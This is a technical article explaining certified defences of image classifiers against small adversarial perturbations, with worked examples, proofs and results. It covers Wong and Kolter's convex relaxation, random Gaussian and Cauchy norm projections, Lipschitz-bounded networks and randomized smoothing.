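$$J = -\nu_1 \cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon\|\nu_1\|_* \;-\; \sum_i \nu_{i+1}\cdot b_i \;+\; \sum_i \sum_{j\ \text{straddling}} l_{ij}[\nu_{ij}]_+.$$

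The margin is at least $J$ everywhere in the ball. The first and third terms together are the value of a linear function at the image. The second is the most that an attacker can reduce that value, and the fourth is the amount by which relaxing the ReLUs lowers the bound.

Wong and colleagues extended the construction to networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers. The dual network keeps these connections but reverses their direction. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, fits the construction only if one treats those statistics as fixed. Wong and colleagues found that it may speed up training but loosens the bound, because it centres the activations near zero, where units' input bounds straddle zero.

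### A network with two hidden units

Take two inputs, $x = (1, 0)$, and two ReLUs, A and B, with inputs

$$\hat z_A = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2, \qquad \hat z_B = 4x_1 - 3x_2.$$

The margin is $z_B - z_A + 1$. At $x$, the ReLU inputs are 1 and 4, so the margin is 4. The ℓ2 budget is 0.4.

Both weight vectors have length 5, so an attacker can move each ReLU's input by up to $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. The input of A ranges from −1 to 3, so A straddles. The input of B ranges from 2 to 6, so B is always on. The slope for A is $3/(3+1) = 0.75$, and its output is at most $0.75(\hat z_A + 1)$. Hence

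$$\text{margin} \ \ge\ \hat z_B - 0.75\,\hat z_A + 0.25 .$$

The right-hand side is linear in the input, with weight vector $-\nu_1 = (1.75, -6)$. This vector has length 6.25, and the right-hand side equals 3.5 at $x$, so $J = 3.5 - 0.4 \times 6.25 = 1$ and the image has a certificate.

The true worst case in this network is $4 - 2\sqrt 2 \approx 1.17$, so loosening A lowers the bound by 0.17. Combining the separate ranges of A and B would give a much looser bound. With B at its lowest (2) and A at its highest (3), the margin would be 0, which isn't enough for a certificate. No single perturbation can produce both extremes, and the backward pass accounts for this by tracing both units to the same input.

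In deeper networks, combining separate ranges layer by layer gives much looser bounds than the relaxation does. Wong and Kolter give an example with four hidden layers of 100 units, random weights and small ℓ∞ perturbations. The true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85, and their relaxation gave nearly the same range. The layer-by-layer method gave −11.68 to 13.47.

### Why exact bounds take quadratic time

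In the example, the limits for A and B came directly from their weight vectors, but deeper units need the full calculation. If $c$ picks out a single hidden unit instead of a margin, $J$ is a lower limit on that unit's input, and using $-c$ gives the upper limit. Only the sign of $\nu_1$ changes between the two, so both limits use the same norm. Wong and Kolter compute the limits from the first layer up, using each layer's limits to fix the slopes needed for the next.

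For a layer with $n$ units, $\nu_1$ becomes a matrix with one column per unit,

$$\nu_1 = -\,W_1^\top D_2 W_2^\top \cdots D_i W_i^\top,$$

where each $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes 0, 1 or $u/(u-l)$. A bound needs the norm of every column. Multiplying from the left, starting with a $d \times d$ identity matrix, gives the columns at the cost of one pass per input dimension. The ReLU terms require a similar matrix for every earlier layer, with one row for each straddling unit.

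Doubling the number of hidden units roughly doubles both the number of vectors and the work for each one, so the total work quadruples. Memory also becomes a problem, because training has to keep the intermediate results to compute gradients.

If a Gaussian matrix $G$ with $r$ rows replaces the identity matrix, only $r$ vectors must pass through the layers. The length of each column of $G\nu_1$, divided by $\sqrt r$, estimates $\|\nu_1\|_2$ for the corresponding unit. Since $r$ stays fixed as the network grows, doubling the number of units doubles the work.

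This depends on Wong and Kolter's choice of $\alpha$. With any other value, the slope of a straddling ReLU would depend on the sign of $\hat\nu$, which differs between units in the later layer. No single matrix $D$ would then work for all of those units, and a random vector sent through the layers would not give the right inner products. Fixing $\alpha$ this way may loosen the bound, because the best $\alpha$ can differ from unit to unit. Wong and Kolter compared their bound with exact solutions of the linear program on digit classifiers and found it extremely tight for a network trained with the bound, but looser for random and conventionally trained networks.

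Wong and colleagues measured the difference in cost on a single convolutional layer, increasing the number of filters. The exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units on one graphics card. The version with random projections handled 4.2 million units in 0.96 seconds, and its running time grew in a straight line. (These timings are for the Cauchy version, but a Gaussian vector takes as much work to send through a layer as a Cauchy one.)

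One pass over the CIFAR-10 training images took 48 seconds for a network with 6,244 hidden units and 466 seconds for one with 62,464, so time and units both increased about tenfold. A residual network (ResNet), which has more layers and skip connections, took 1,685 seconds with 107,496 units, 3.6 times as long as the larger of those two networks for 1.7 times as many units. Depth probably explains part of this. Each layer of ReLUs adds a term to the limits of all later layers, and estimating that term requires a new set of $r$ random vectors starting at that layer. The computation grows linearly with the number of units if the number of layers is fixed, but faster if the extra units come as extra layers.

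### The ReLU terms need ℓ1 norms

Wong and Kolter note that changing the attack norm changes only one part of $J$, the norm of $\nu_1$, which becomes the dual of the new attack norm. For ℓ2 perturbations, this is $\|\nu_1\|_2$, which Gaussian projections estimate. The sums over straddling units keep the same form because they come from the triangles, and they depend on the norm ball only through the limits $l$ and $u$.

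Those sums are also expensive, and they are not ℓ2 norms. Because $[\nu]_+ = (|\nu| + \nu)/2$ and every $l_j$ in the sum is negative,

$$\sum_j l_j[\nu_j]_+ = \frac12\Big(-\sum_j |l_j\nu_j| + \sum_j l_j\nu_j\Big).$$

The last sum is linear, so passing one extra vector through the network computes it for every unit in a later layer. The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of the vector with entries $l_j\nu_j$. Gaussian projections can't estimate this norm, because the distribution of a vector's projection depends only on the vector's ℓ2 norm.

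Using the ℓ2 length instead of the ℓ1 norm would make the bound much too optimistic. Suppose a layer has 100 straddling units, each with $|l_j\nu_j| = 0.05$, and half of them have positive $\nu_j$. The ℓ1 norm is 5 and the linear sum is 0, so the correct penalty is 2.5. The ℓ2 length is 0.5, which would give a penalty of 0.25.

A method that uses random projections throughout therefore needs Gaussian projections for the input term and Cauchy projections for the ReLU terms, even for ℓ2 perturbations. Wong and colleagues describe their ℓ2 experiments only as replacing the ℓ1 norm in the objective with the ℓ2 norm and Cauchy projections with Gaussian ones. This most naturally refers to the input term alone. That reading fits the release notes for *convex_adversarial*, locuslab's code for the paper, which list "code for L2 perturbations in the input space" as an addition in version 0.4.

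One could also compute the ReLU terms exactly and use random projections only for the input term. This would take one vector per straddling unit, which is practical when few units straddle. In the digit classifier that Wong and Kolter trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, straddling units were a small minority in every layer, and about 90% of the units in the third layer were always off. Early in training, or in a conventionally trained network, many more units can straddle.

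### Training with estimates and certifying without them

This method rarely gives useful certificates for a network trained in the usual way, so Wong and Kolter build the bound into training. For each rival class, $-J$ is an upper bound on how far the rival's score can exceed the correct one. They replace the network's scores in the usual loss function with these bounds. The resulting loss is at least as large as the loss that the worst perturbation could cause. Gradient descent can reduce it directly because every step in computing it, including the bounds on hidden units, is differentiable.

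Training tolerates noisy norm estimates well. Estimates that are 10% too high for one image and 10% too low for the next still push the weights in roughly the right direction, much as gradients from small batches do. But with $r = 50$, a Gaussian estimate falls below the true norm about 53% of the time, so a positive $J$ computed from raw estimates does not certify robustness.

Wong and colleagues point out that the final evaluation can use exact norms. Evaluation doesn't require gradients, so it doesn't have to store the intermediate results that exhaust memory during training. The exact calculation is still slow, but it runs only once per test image instead of at every weight update. With exact norms, the certificate contains no randomness, and the projections affect only the weights that training produces.

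If even one exact evaluation took too much compute, one could enlarge the estimates until they are almost certainly high enough. The lower-tail bound for Gaussian projections implies that covering all 62,464 hidden units of the larger plain CIFAR-10 network simultaneously with 99% probability would require multiplying every estimated norm by about 2 at $r = 50$, or by about 1.36 at $r = 200$ (assuming fresh random vectors for each layer). Doubling every norm would make the bounds too loose to be useful in a deep network, because wider limits in one layer make more units straddle zero, which widens the limits in the next layer again. These factors cover only the input terms, and the ReLU terms would need a separate allowance.

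### Results for ℓ2 perturbations

Wong and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They report robust error, the share of test images without a certificate for the correct class. This is an upper bound on the share of images that could be misclassified under some perturbation within the budget. The small network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer of 100 units, and the large one has four convolutional layers and two fully connected hidden layers of 512 units each. Training used 50 projections except in the row marked "exact". Budgets refer to pixel values from 0 to 1.

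| Data and ℓ2 budget | Network | Robust error | Ordinary error | Cascade: robust | Cascade: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Small, exact | 56.48% | 11.86% | 24.42% | 19.57% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Small | 56.32% | 13.11% | 25.34% | 20.93% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Large | 55.47% | 11.88% | 26.16% | 24.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Small | 53.73% | 44.72% | 50.13% | 48.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Large | 49.40% | 40.24% | 41.36% | 41.16% |
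| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | ResNet | 48.04% | 38.80% | 41.44% | 41.28% |

The first two rows test the projections directly. Replacing exact norms with estimates changed the robust error by 0.16 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty from having 10,000 test images. The ordinary error was 1.25 points higher, which could be an effect of noisier training or just variation between runs. These results are good evidence that 50 projections are enough for a small digit classifier. There is no such comparison for CIFAR-10 because, of the two datasets, Wong and colleagues could easily run exact training only on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 rows do show that the projections made larger networks trainable and that these networks did better, with robust error falling from 53.73% for the small network to 48.04% for the ResNet.

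Even so, the ResNet misclassified 38.80% of unperturbed images, while conventional networks of the time misclassified about 5%. Wong and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the penalty on $\varepsilon\|\nu_1\|_*$ in the loss function. The easiest way to reduce that norm is to shrink the weights, and many filters in their trained networks became exactly zero, so a large network used only part of its capacity.

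To make up for this, they train cascades. After training a first network, they remove the training images that it certifies, train a second network on the rest, and repeat. A new image goes to each network in turn until one certifies its own prediction, and the cascade returns that prediction. Cascading lowered the robust error in every row, by about 30 points in the MNIST rows, but raised the ordinary error, which ended up close to the robust error.

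The cascade figures deserve less trust than the others because the second network's certificate guarantees its own prediction throughout the perturbation ball, but not that the cascade will use that prediction. Suppose the first network misclassifies an image without certifying its prediction, and the second network certifies the right class. The image then counts as robust. But a perturbation within the budget may move the image to a point where the first network certifies the wrong class, and the cascade then returns that class. So 48.04% is an upper bound on the ResNet's error under attack (given exact norms), but 41.44% is not necessarily one for the cascade.

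The MNIST errors are higher than those for ℓ∞ perturbations, but the ℓ2 budget of 1.58 is large. Wong and colleagues report that any two digits in the data are at least 3.24 apart in Euclidean distance, so balls of radius 1.58 around the closest pair would be only 0.08 apart. A perfectly robust classifier is still possible for those images, but its boundary would have to pass through that gap. A large budget also widens the bounds on every hidden unit, so more units have an input range that includes zero, which makes the relaxation looser. Some of the uncertified images may therefore be safe.

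### Where the radius of 36/255 comes from

Wong and colleagues chose their ℓ2 budgets to match the ℓ∞ budgets in their main experiments. They wanted a ball of about the same volume as the ℓ∞ cube, and used the conversion

$$\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{\frac d\pi}\;\varepsilon_\infty .$$

They describe it as an overestimate within a constant factor, which is about 1.16 at these dimensions. The cube has volume $(2\varepsilon_\infty)^d$ and the ball has volume $\pi^{d/2}\varepsilon_2^d/\Gamma(d/2+1)$. Setting these equal and applying Stirling's formula gives a radius of about $\sqrt{2d/(\pi e)}\,\varepsilon_\infty$.

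For MNIST, $d = 28 \times 28 = 784$ and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, so the conversion gives 1.58 as reported. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget is 2/255. The reported 36/255 follows if $d = 32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$, the number of pixels. But each pixel has three colour values that the attacker can change separately. With $d = 3{,}072$, the conversion gives about 62.5/255.

The discrepancy affects how the results compare with those for ℓ∞, but not the certificates themselves, since each holds for its stated radius. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 111/255, about three times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A certificate at that radius covers changing every value by at most about 0.65/255, less than one step of an 8-bit image. Matching volumes is a weak basis for comparison in any case, because in 3,072 dimensions a ball with a 1% larger radius has about $10^{13}$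 times the volume.

Later work nevertheless adopted the radius of 36/255. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) describe it as widely used for one family of certified networks, and they also report results at two and three times that radius.

### Certified accuracy at 36/255 since then

That family is the Lipschitz-bounded networks, which now certify far more images at 36/255 than the convex relaxation did in 2018. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $L$ times that distance. If the whole vector of scores has constant $L$ in the ℓ2 norm, any single margin has a constant of at most $\sqrt2\,L$, because the vector $c$ has length $\sqrt2$. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate: with $m(x)$ now the margin over the closest rival, the prediction cannot change within a radius of

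$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt 2\,L}.$$

The margin comes from one forward pass. $L$ is the same for every image, so certification doesn't require computing bounds on hidden units or estimating norms per image.

Finding a small enough $L$ is difficult. In an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors gives a very loose bound, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this by using orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weight matrices, which stretch every direction by a factor of about 1. The product of these factors is also about 1, and multiplying them loosens the bound only slightly.

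In the network with two hidden units, the two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so the first layer stretches every input direction by a factor of exactly 5. The output weights, 1 and −1, have length $\sqrt2$. The product of 5 and $\sqrt2$ is about 7.07, so a perturbation of size 0.4 can reduce the margin of 4 by at most $0.4 \times 7.07 \approx 2.83$. This leaves a margin of at least 1.17, which is the true worst case and a better bound than the relaxation's 1.

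*LipNeXt* builds a large image classifier from such parts. Its training method keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. Between the matrix multiplications, the network shifts some features to neighbouring positions in the image and replaces others with their absolute values, and neither operation can increase a distance. The table compares its certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error, with that of the 2018 ResNet.

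| CIFAR-10 at 36/255 | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, ResNet | 4 million | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |

Network size accounts for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. Hu and colleagues list eight earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, trained without generated images, that certify between 61.4% and 70.6% of images. The smallest has 18 million parameters. On ImageNet, which Wong and Kolter considered out of reach for their method, a LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters certifies 41.2% of images at the same radius and classifies 57.0% correctly without perturbations.

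Every layer of these networks has to satisfy the Lipschitz bound, a restriction that the relaxation does not impose. This rules out standard attention layers, the main component of transformers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The relaxation also applies to a network that someone else has already trained, although its bounds may then be too loose to certify much.

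Randomized smoothing is the other main way to certify against ℓ2 perturbations. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the winning class would receive a share $p$ of the votes in the long run, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the winner, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a radius of 36/255 requires a share of about 71%.

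Smoothing also uses Gaussian vectors, but adds them to the input as noise. Its guarantee comes from averaging over this noise and holds for any underlying classifier, so it doesn't require the norms of weight vectors and works with networks of any size or design. However, each prediction requires many runs of the network, and the certificate holds only with high probability because a finite number of votes can only estimate $p$.

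Smoothing results are hard to compare with those above because researchers usually report them at larger radii. On ImageNet, a common radius is 1, about seven times 36/255. At that radius, Hu and colleagues' best model certifies 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz-bounded network they tested it against.

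## Cauchy projections for ℓ∞ perturbations

An ℓ∞ attack can lower the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the ℓ1 norm of the weight vector, but Gaussian projections estimate the ℓ2 norm. Multiplying the ℓ2 norm by $\sqrt d$ gives an upper bound on the ℓ1 norm, but for CIFAR-10 that bound can be 55 times too high. Cauchy projections are better suited to estimating the ℓ1 norm, because a weighted sum of independent standard Cauchy variables has a scale equal to the ℓ1 norm of the weights. However, they also produce very large outliers.

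### Weighted sums of Cauchy variables

The standard Cauchy distribution has density $1/(\pi(1+z^2))$. It is the distribution of the tangent of an angle chosen uniformly between −90° and 90°. The density looks like a bell curve, but its tails shrink slowly. About one draw in 157 is larger than 100 in absolute value, whereas a standard normal variable exceeds 5 less than once in a million draws.

The characteristic function of a random variable $z$ is the mean of $e^{itz}$ as a function of $t$. It determines the distribution, and for a sum of independent variables it is the product of the separate characteristic functions. For a standard Cauchy variable it equals $e^{-|t|}$. If $c$ is a vector of $d$ independent Cauchy variables, then

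$$E\,e^{it\,(c\cdot a)} = \prod_{i=1}^d e^{-|a_i t|} = e^{-|t|\,\|a\|_1}.$$

This is the characteristic function of a standard Cauchy variable multiplied by $\|a\|_1$, so $c \cdot a$ is Cauchy with scale equal to the ℓ1 norm of $a$. For normal variables the exponent is $-t^2/2$, so the squares of the weights add up and the scale is the ℓ2 norm.

Li and colleagues treat the normal and Cauchy distributions as members of one family, the stable distributions. A distribution is $p$-stable if a weighted sum of independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw times the ℓp norm of the weights. The normal distribution is 2-stable and the Cauchy distribution is 1-stable. Stable distributions exist only for $p$ up to 2, so the approach does not extend to ℓ1 attacks, whose dual norm is ℓ∞.

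It remains to estimate the scale from $r$ products $x_j = c_j \cdot a$. Gaussian projections average the squared products, but averaging fails here because the mean of $|z|$ is infinite. Up to a cutoff $T$, its integral is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^T \frac{z}{1+z^2}\,dz = \frac{1}{\pi}\log(1+T^2),$$

which grows without limit as $T$ does. In practice, the average of $|x_1|, \dots, |x_r|$ never settles down and drifts upward roughly in proportion to $\log r$. The signed average is no better. By the stability property with weights $1/r$, the average of a million Cauchy variables has exactly the same distribution as one of them.

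### Three estimators of the scale

The simplest remedy is to take the median of the absolute products. The probability that $|c \cdot a|$ is at most $t$ is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(t/\|a\|_1)$, which is one half at $t = \|a\|_1$, so the median estimates the norm, and a few huge products hardly affect it. Indyk proposed this estimator in 2000 for data streams, such as traffic through an internet router, which can update a short sketch with every packet but can't store all the counts.

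Li and colleagues analysed the median and two alternatives. One is the geometric mean,

$$\hat D = \prod_{j=1}^r |x_j|^{1/r}.$$

Taking the $r$-th root limits the effect of outliers, because $|z|^\lambda$ has a finite mean, $1/\cos(\lambda\pi/2)$, whenever $-1 < \lambda < 1$. The $r$ factors are independent, so their means multiply, and $\hat D$ is on average $1/\cos^r(\pi/2r)$ times the true norm. Multiplying $\hat D$ by $\cos^r(\pi/2r)$ removes this bias.

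The other alternative is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the scale under which the observed products would have been most probable. It solves

$$\sum_{j=1}^r \frac{2\hat D^2}{x_j^2 + \hat D^2} = r,$$

which takes a few steps of Newton's method. For large $r$ no other standard estimator has a lower variance.

For the weight vector (3, 4, 12), whose ℓ1 norm is 19, suppose that five Cauchy vectors give products of 5.1, 15.4, 24.7, 25.2 and −378. The last comes from the draw (−2.4, 0.3, −31.0), in which the largest weight met an outlier. The mean of the absolute values is 89.7, which is useless. The three estimators do much better:

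| Estimator | Raw | Corrected for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 24.7 | 18.8 |
| Geometric mean | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 22.0 | 17.6 |

With only five draws, these figures are accurate partly by luck, but the size of the corrections is typical. The raw median is on average 31% too high at $r = 5$, 12% too high at $r = 11$ and about 2.5% too high at $r = 51$. The distribution is lopsided because an estimate can be several times too high but never more than 100% too low. Dividing by the known bias also reduces the variance.

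This bias is in the safer direction for robust training, because overestimating a norm lowers the bound on the margin. A network trained with raw medians therefore faces a slightly harsher penalty on average than it would with exact norms. A Gaussian estimate of the ℓ2 norm has the opposite bias, so it underestimates the norm on average. For odd $r$, however, the median still falls below the true norm exactly half of the time, so a single estimate is still not a certificate.

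### How many more projections the ℓ1 norm needs

The table compares the three estimators with the Gaussian estimate of an ℓ2 norm. The standard deviations are relative to the norm and hold for large $r$.

| | Gaussian, ℓ2 | Median, ℓ1 | Geometric mean, ℓ1 | Maximum likelihood, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $1/\sqrt{2r}$ | $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$ | $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$ | $\sqrt{2/r}$ |
| At r = 50 | 10% | 22% | 22% | 20% |
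| Raw bias at r = 50 | −0.5% | +2.5% | +2.5% | +2% |
| Projections for 5% | 200 | 987 | 987 | 800 |

The median and the geometric mean need $\pi^2/2 \approx 4.9$ times as many projections as the Gaussian estimate for the same accuracy, and the maximum-likelihood estimate needs four times as many. Li and colleagues describe the median and the geometric mean as about 80% efficient, meaning that the maximum-likelihood estimate reaches the same variance with 80% as many projections. At small $r$, the geometric mean is considerably more accurate than the median.

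The geometric mean also has a neat tail bound. Apply Markov's inequality to $\hat D^{sr}$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1. Each factor $|x_j|^s$ has mean $\|a\|_1^s/\cos(\pi s/2)$, so

$$\Pr\big[\hat D \ge (1+\eta)\|a\|_1\big] \le (1+\eta)^{-sr}\cos^{-r}(\pi s/2).$$

The best choice of $s$ satisfies $\tan(\pi s/2) = u$, where $u = \frac{2}{\pi}\log(1+\eta)$. Substituting it gives

$$\Pr\big[\hat D \ge (1+\eta)\|a\|_1\big] \le \exp\!\Big(-r\big(u\arctan u - \tfrac12\log(1+u^2)\big)\Big).$$

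The same formula with $u = \frac{2}{\pi}\log(1-\eta)$ bounds the probability that the estimate is at most $(1-\eta)\|a\|_1$. For small $\eta$ the exponent is about $-2r\eta^2/\pi^2$, which is again smaller in magnitude by a factor of 4.9 than the exponent $-r\eta^2$ for a Gaussian estimate of length.

This bound requires 2,880 projections to estimate one ℓ1 norm to within 10% with 99% probability. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so at that accuracy one might as well calculate the norm exactly. Cauchy projections save work only when a rougher estimate is enough or the input is much larger.

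### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A union bound over pairs turns the tail bound into an ℓ1 version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. With $r$ of order $\log n/\eta^2$, we can recover every pairwise ℓ1 distance among $n$ points from their sketches to within a factor of $1 \pm \eta$. This seems to contradict a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Dimension Reduction in l1* (Brinkman and Charikar, 2003).

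A map has distortion $D$ if, after rescaling, it stretches no distance and shrinks none by more than a factor of $D$. By the theorem, some sets of $n$ points in ℓ1 space can be mapped into an $r$-dimensional ℓ1 space with distortion $D$ only if $r$ is at least $n^{c/D^2}$, where $c$ is a constant. For a fixed distortion this is a power of $n$, whereas the Euclidean case needs only a dimension logarithmic in $n$. Andoni, Charikar, Neiman and Nguyen proved in 2011 that $r$ must be almost $n$ if the distortion has to be close to 1.

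In *Embedding the diamond graph in Lp and dimension reduction in L1*, Lee and Naor gave a two-page proof of the first result. The points come from a diamond graph, which is built by replacing an edge of length 1 with a square of four edges of length 1/2, then replacing each of those edges with a smaller square, and so on for $k$ levels. Distance is the length of the shortest path, so both diagonals of every square are as long as two of its sides. Ordinary squares have this property under ℓ1 distance, where the opposite corners of a square with side 1/2 are 1 apart, but under Euclidean distance those corners are only about 0.71 apart.

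Lee and Naor showed that every ℓp norm with $p$ between 1 and 2 fails in the same way, though only slightly when $p$ is close to 1. These failures accumulate over the levels, so the distortion is at least $\sqrt{1+(p-1)k}$. In $r$ dimensions, the ℓ1 norm and the ℓp norm with $p = 1 + 1/\log r$ differ by at most a constant factor, so the same bound holds for ℓ1 up to a constant. Since $p - 1 = 1/\log r$ and $k$ is proportional to $\log n$, $D^2$ must be at least of order $\log n/\log r$, which rearranges to the theorem.

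*Entropy-based Bounds on Dimension Reduction in L1* (Regev, 2011) derives both lower bounds by counting information. A good embedding sends each edge of such a graph to a vector with ℓ1 norm close to 1. Once positive and negative entries are separated, they can serve as probabilities over the $r$ coordinates. A single coordinate drawn from this distribution is enough to guess, level by level, where the edge lies. That coordinate carries at most $\log_2 r$ bits, and locating the edge takes a number of bits proportional to $\log n$.

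None of this limits Cauchy projections, because the median of a sketch is not a distance. The sketches (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have median 0, but their sum (1, 1, 0) has median 1, which violates the triangle inequality. The geometric mean violates it too, so search algorithms that rely on the triangle inequality can't use these estimates as distances. *Linear Dimension Reduction a Function of the 1-Norm* (2019) gives a true distance between Cauchy sketches, but it preserves only a concave function of the ℓ1 distance and requires $r$ to grow with the square of $\log n$. Bounding an adversarial perturbation requires only the norm of each weight vector separately, so the estimates don't need to satisfy the triangle inequality.

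### Estimating the ReLU terms

The same method covers the ReLU terms in the bound on the margin. Since $[x]_+ = (|x| + x)/2$, each sum $\sum_j l_j[\nu_j]_+$ over straddling units is half of a linear sum minus half of an ℓ1 norm. Wong and colleagues estimate it as

$$\sum_j l_j[\nu_j]_+ \approx \frac12\Big(-\operatorname*{median}_{k=1,\dots,r}\Big|\sum_j C_{kj}\,l_j\nu_j\Big| + \sum_j l_j\nu_j\Big),$$

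where the $C_{kj}$ are independent Cauchy variables.

In practice, one draws $r$ Cauchy vectors at the layer in question, multiplies each entry by its $l_j$, sets the entries of all other units to zero and sends the result forward through the remaining linear maps. This gives the inner sums for every unit of a later layer at once. One more vector, with entries $l_j$, gives the linear sum. (The main text of the paper misprints the scaling factors, but the derivation in its appendix has them right.)

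The subtraction can make the relative error much larger than 22%. In the earlier example with 100 straddling units, the ℓ1 norm is 5, and an estimate from 50 projections has a standard deviation of about 1.1. The ReLU term is −2.5 when half of the $\nu_j$ are positive, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.55. If all of the $\nu_j$ are negative, the true term is 0, but the standard deviation is still 0.55. About half of the estimates are then positive and increase the estimated margin, even though the true term can never be positive.

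The median also reduces the computation needed for training. For each unit, its derivative involves only the one or two products in the middle of the ranking, so backpropagation can ignore the rest of the $r$ products.

### Results for ℓ∞ perturbations

Wong and colleagues designed their main experiments for ℓ∞ attacks. The networks have the same structure as in the ℓ2 experiments, and training again used 50 projections except in the row marked "exact".

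| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Robust error | Ordinary error | Cascade: robust | Cascade: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small, exact | 4.48% | 1.26% | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 4.99% | 1.37% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 3.67% | 1.08% | 3.42% | 3.18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 43.10% | 14.87% | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 45.66% | 12.61% | 41.62% | 35.24% |
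| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 52.75% | 38.91% | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 46.59% | 31.28% | 38.84% | 36.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ResNet | 46.11% | 31.72% | 36.41% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 79.25% | 72.24% | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 83.43% | 80.56% | 79.24% | 79.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet | 78.22% | 71.33% | 70.95% | 70.77% |

The first two rows differ by half a percentage point, or 51 of the 10,000 test images. Variation between training runs could explain a gap of that size, but Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, independently saw a small decrease in performance with projections wherever the network was small enough to train with and without them. Their classifiers were trained to resist only the most harmful misclassifications. They therefore used exact norms for MNIST and kept the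 projections for CIFAR-10. The noise probably lowers accuracy slightly, but the large network more than makes up for the loss, and training it without projections would have taken a great deal of computation.

On MNIST, training with ten projections gave about the same test error as exact training. This is surprising because a typical estimate at $r = 10$ is off by about half the norm. But training can work with noisy norms, and the bound on each margin combines thousands of estimates whose errors partly cancel. Wong and colleagues also saw a smaller gap between training and test error with projections, and suggest that the noise helps the network generalise. They checked the estimates on an untrained and a robustly trained convolutional layer. In both, the relative errors were roughly normally distributed and shrank with more projections, and no estimates were badly wrong.

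With ten projections, one pass over the MNIST training images on a single graphics card took less than a minute and used less than 700 megabytes of memory, while the exact method had needed gigabytes. With 50 projections, a pass took 74 seconds for the small network, 667 for the large one and 2,174 for a ResNet. The 60 passes for the CIFAR-10 ResNet took about 28 hours.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best earlier robust error was 80%. The ResNet lowered it to 46.11% and the cascade to 36.41%, but the cascade's guarantee has the same gap as those of the ℓ2 cascades.

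At the larger budgets, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the large network did worse than the small one, probably because the relaxation can lose accuracy in more layers once many units straddle zero. Even at 0.1, widening a small MNIST network lowered the robust error from 6.51% to 4.79%, but doubling the width once more raised it to 5.27%. Faster norm estimates therefore removed a computational obstacle to training large robust networks, but the looseness of the relaxation remained.

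### A certificate that holds with high probability

The robust errors above use exact norms at test time. For networks where even one exact evaluation takes too much computation, Wong and colleagues derived a certificate that uses only projections. It divides every geometric-mean estimate by $1-\eta$. The result is an upper bound on the norm unless the estimate fell below $1-\eta$ times the true value, and the tail bound limits the probability of that. If a certificate needs $N$ estimates and each fails with probability at most $\delta/N$, then all of them hold with probability at least $1-\delta$.

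Their example is the small MNIST network, which has 3,136, 1,568 and 100 units in its three hidden layers. A unit in the first layer needs one estimate, for the input term. A unit in the second needs two and a unit in the third needs three, because each earlier layer of ReLUs adds a term. Altogether,

$$N = 3{,}136 + 2 \times 1{,}568 + 3 \times 100 = 6{,}572.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, each estimate may fail with probability at most $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Wong and colleagues therefore draw ten independent batches of Cauchy vectors and keep the largest of the ten estimates. The largest is too low only if all ten are, so each batch may fail with probability $(1.5 \times 10^{-6})^{1/10} \approx 0.26$. They use 200 vectors per batch and $\eta = 0.22$, which multiplies each estimate by $1/0.78 \approx 1.28$.

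These numbers are safe but larger than necessary. By the tail bound above, 108 vectors per batch would be enough for $\eta = 0.22$, and 200 would allow $\eta$ to be lowered to about 0.17. Splitting the vectors into batches doesn't help either. A single geometric mean over all the vectors needs about 1,075 of them for the same failure probability and the same $\eta$, no more than ten batches of 108. It also gives a tighter limit, because the largest of ten estimates is usually well above the true norm. With batches of 200, the largest estimate is typically 17% to 19% too high before the division by 0.78, which brings the limit to about 1.5 times the norm. One pooled estimate from the same 2,000 vectors typically gives a limit of 1.2 times the norm. Wong and colleagues introduced the batches because they thought that the failure probability couldn't be made arbitrarily small with a fixed number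 of vectors, but the tail bound goes to zero as $\eta$ approaches 1.

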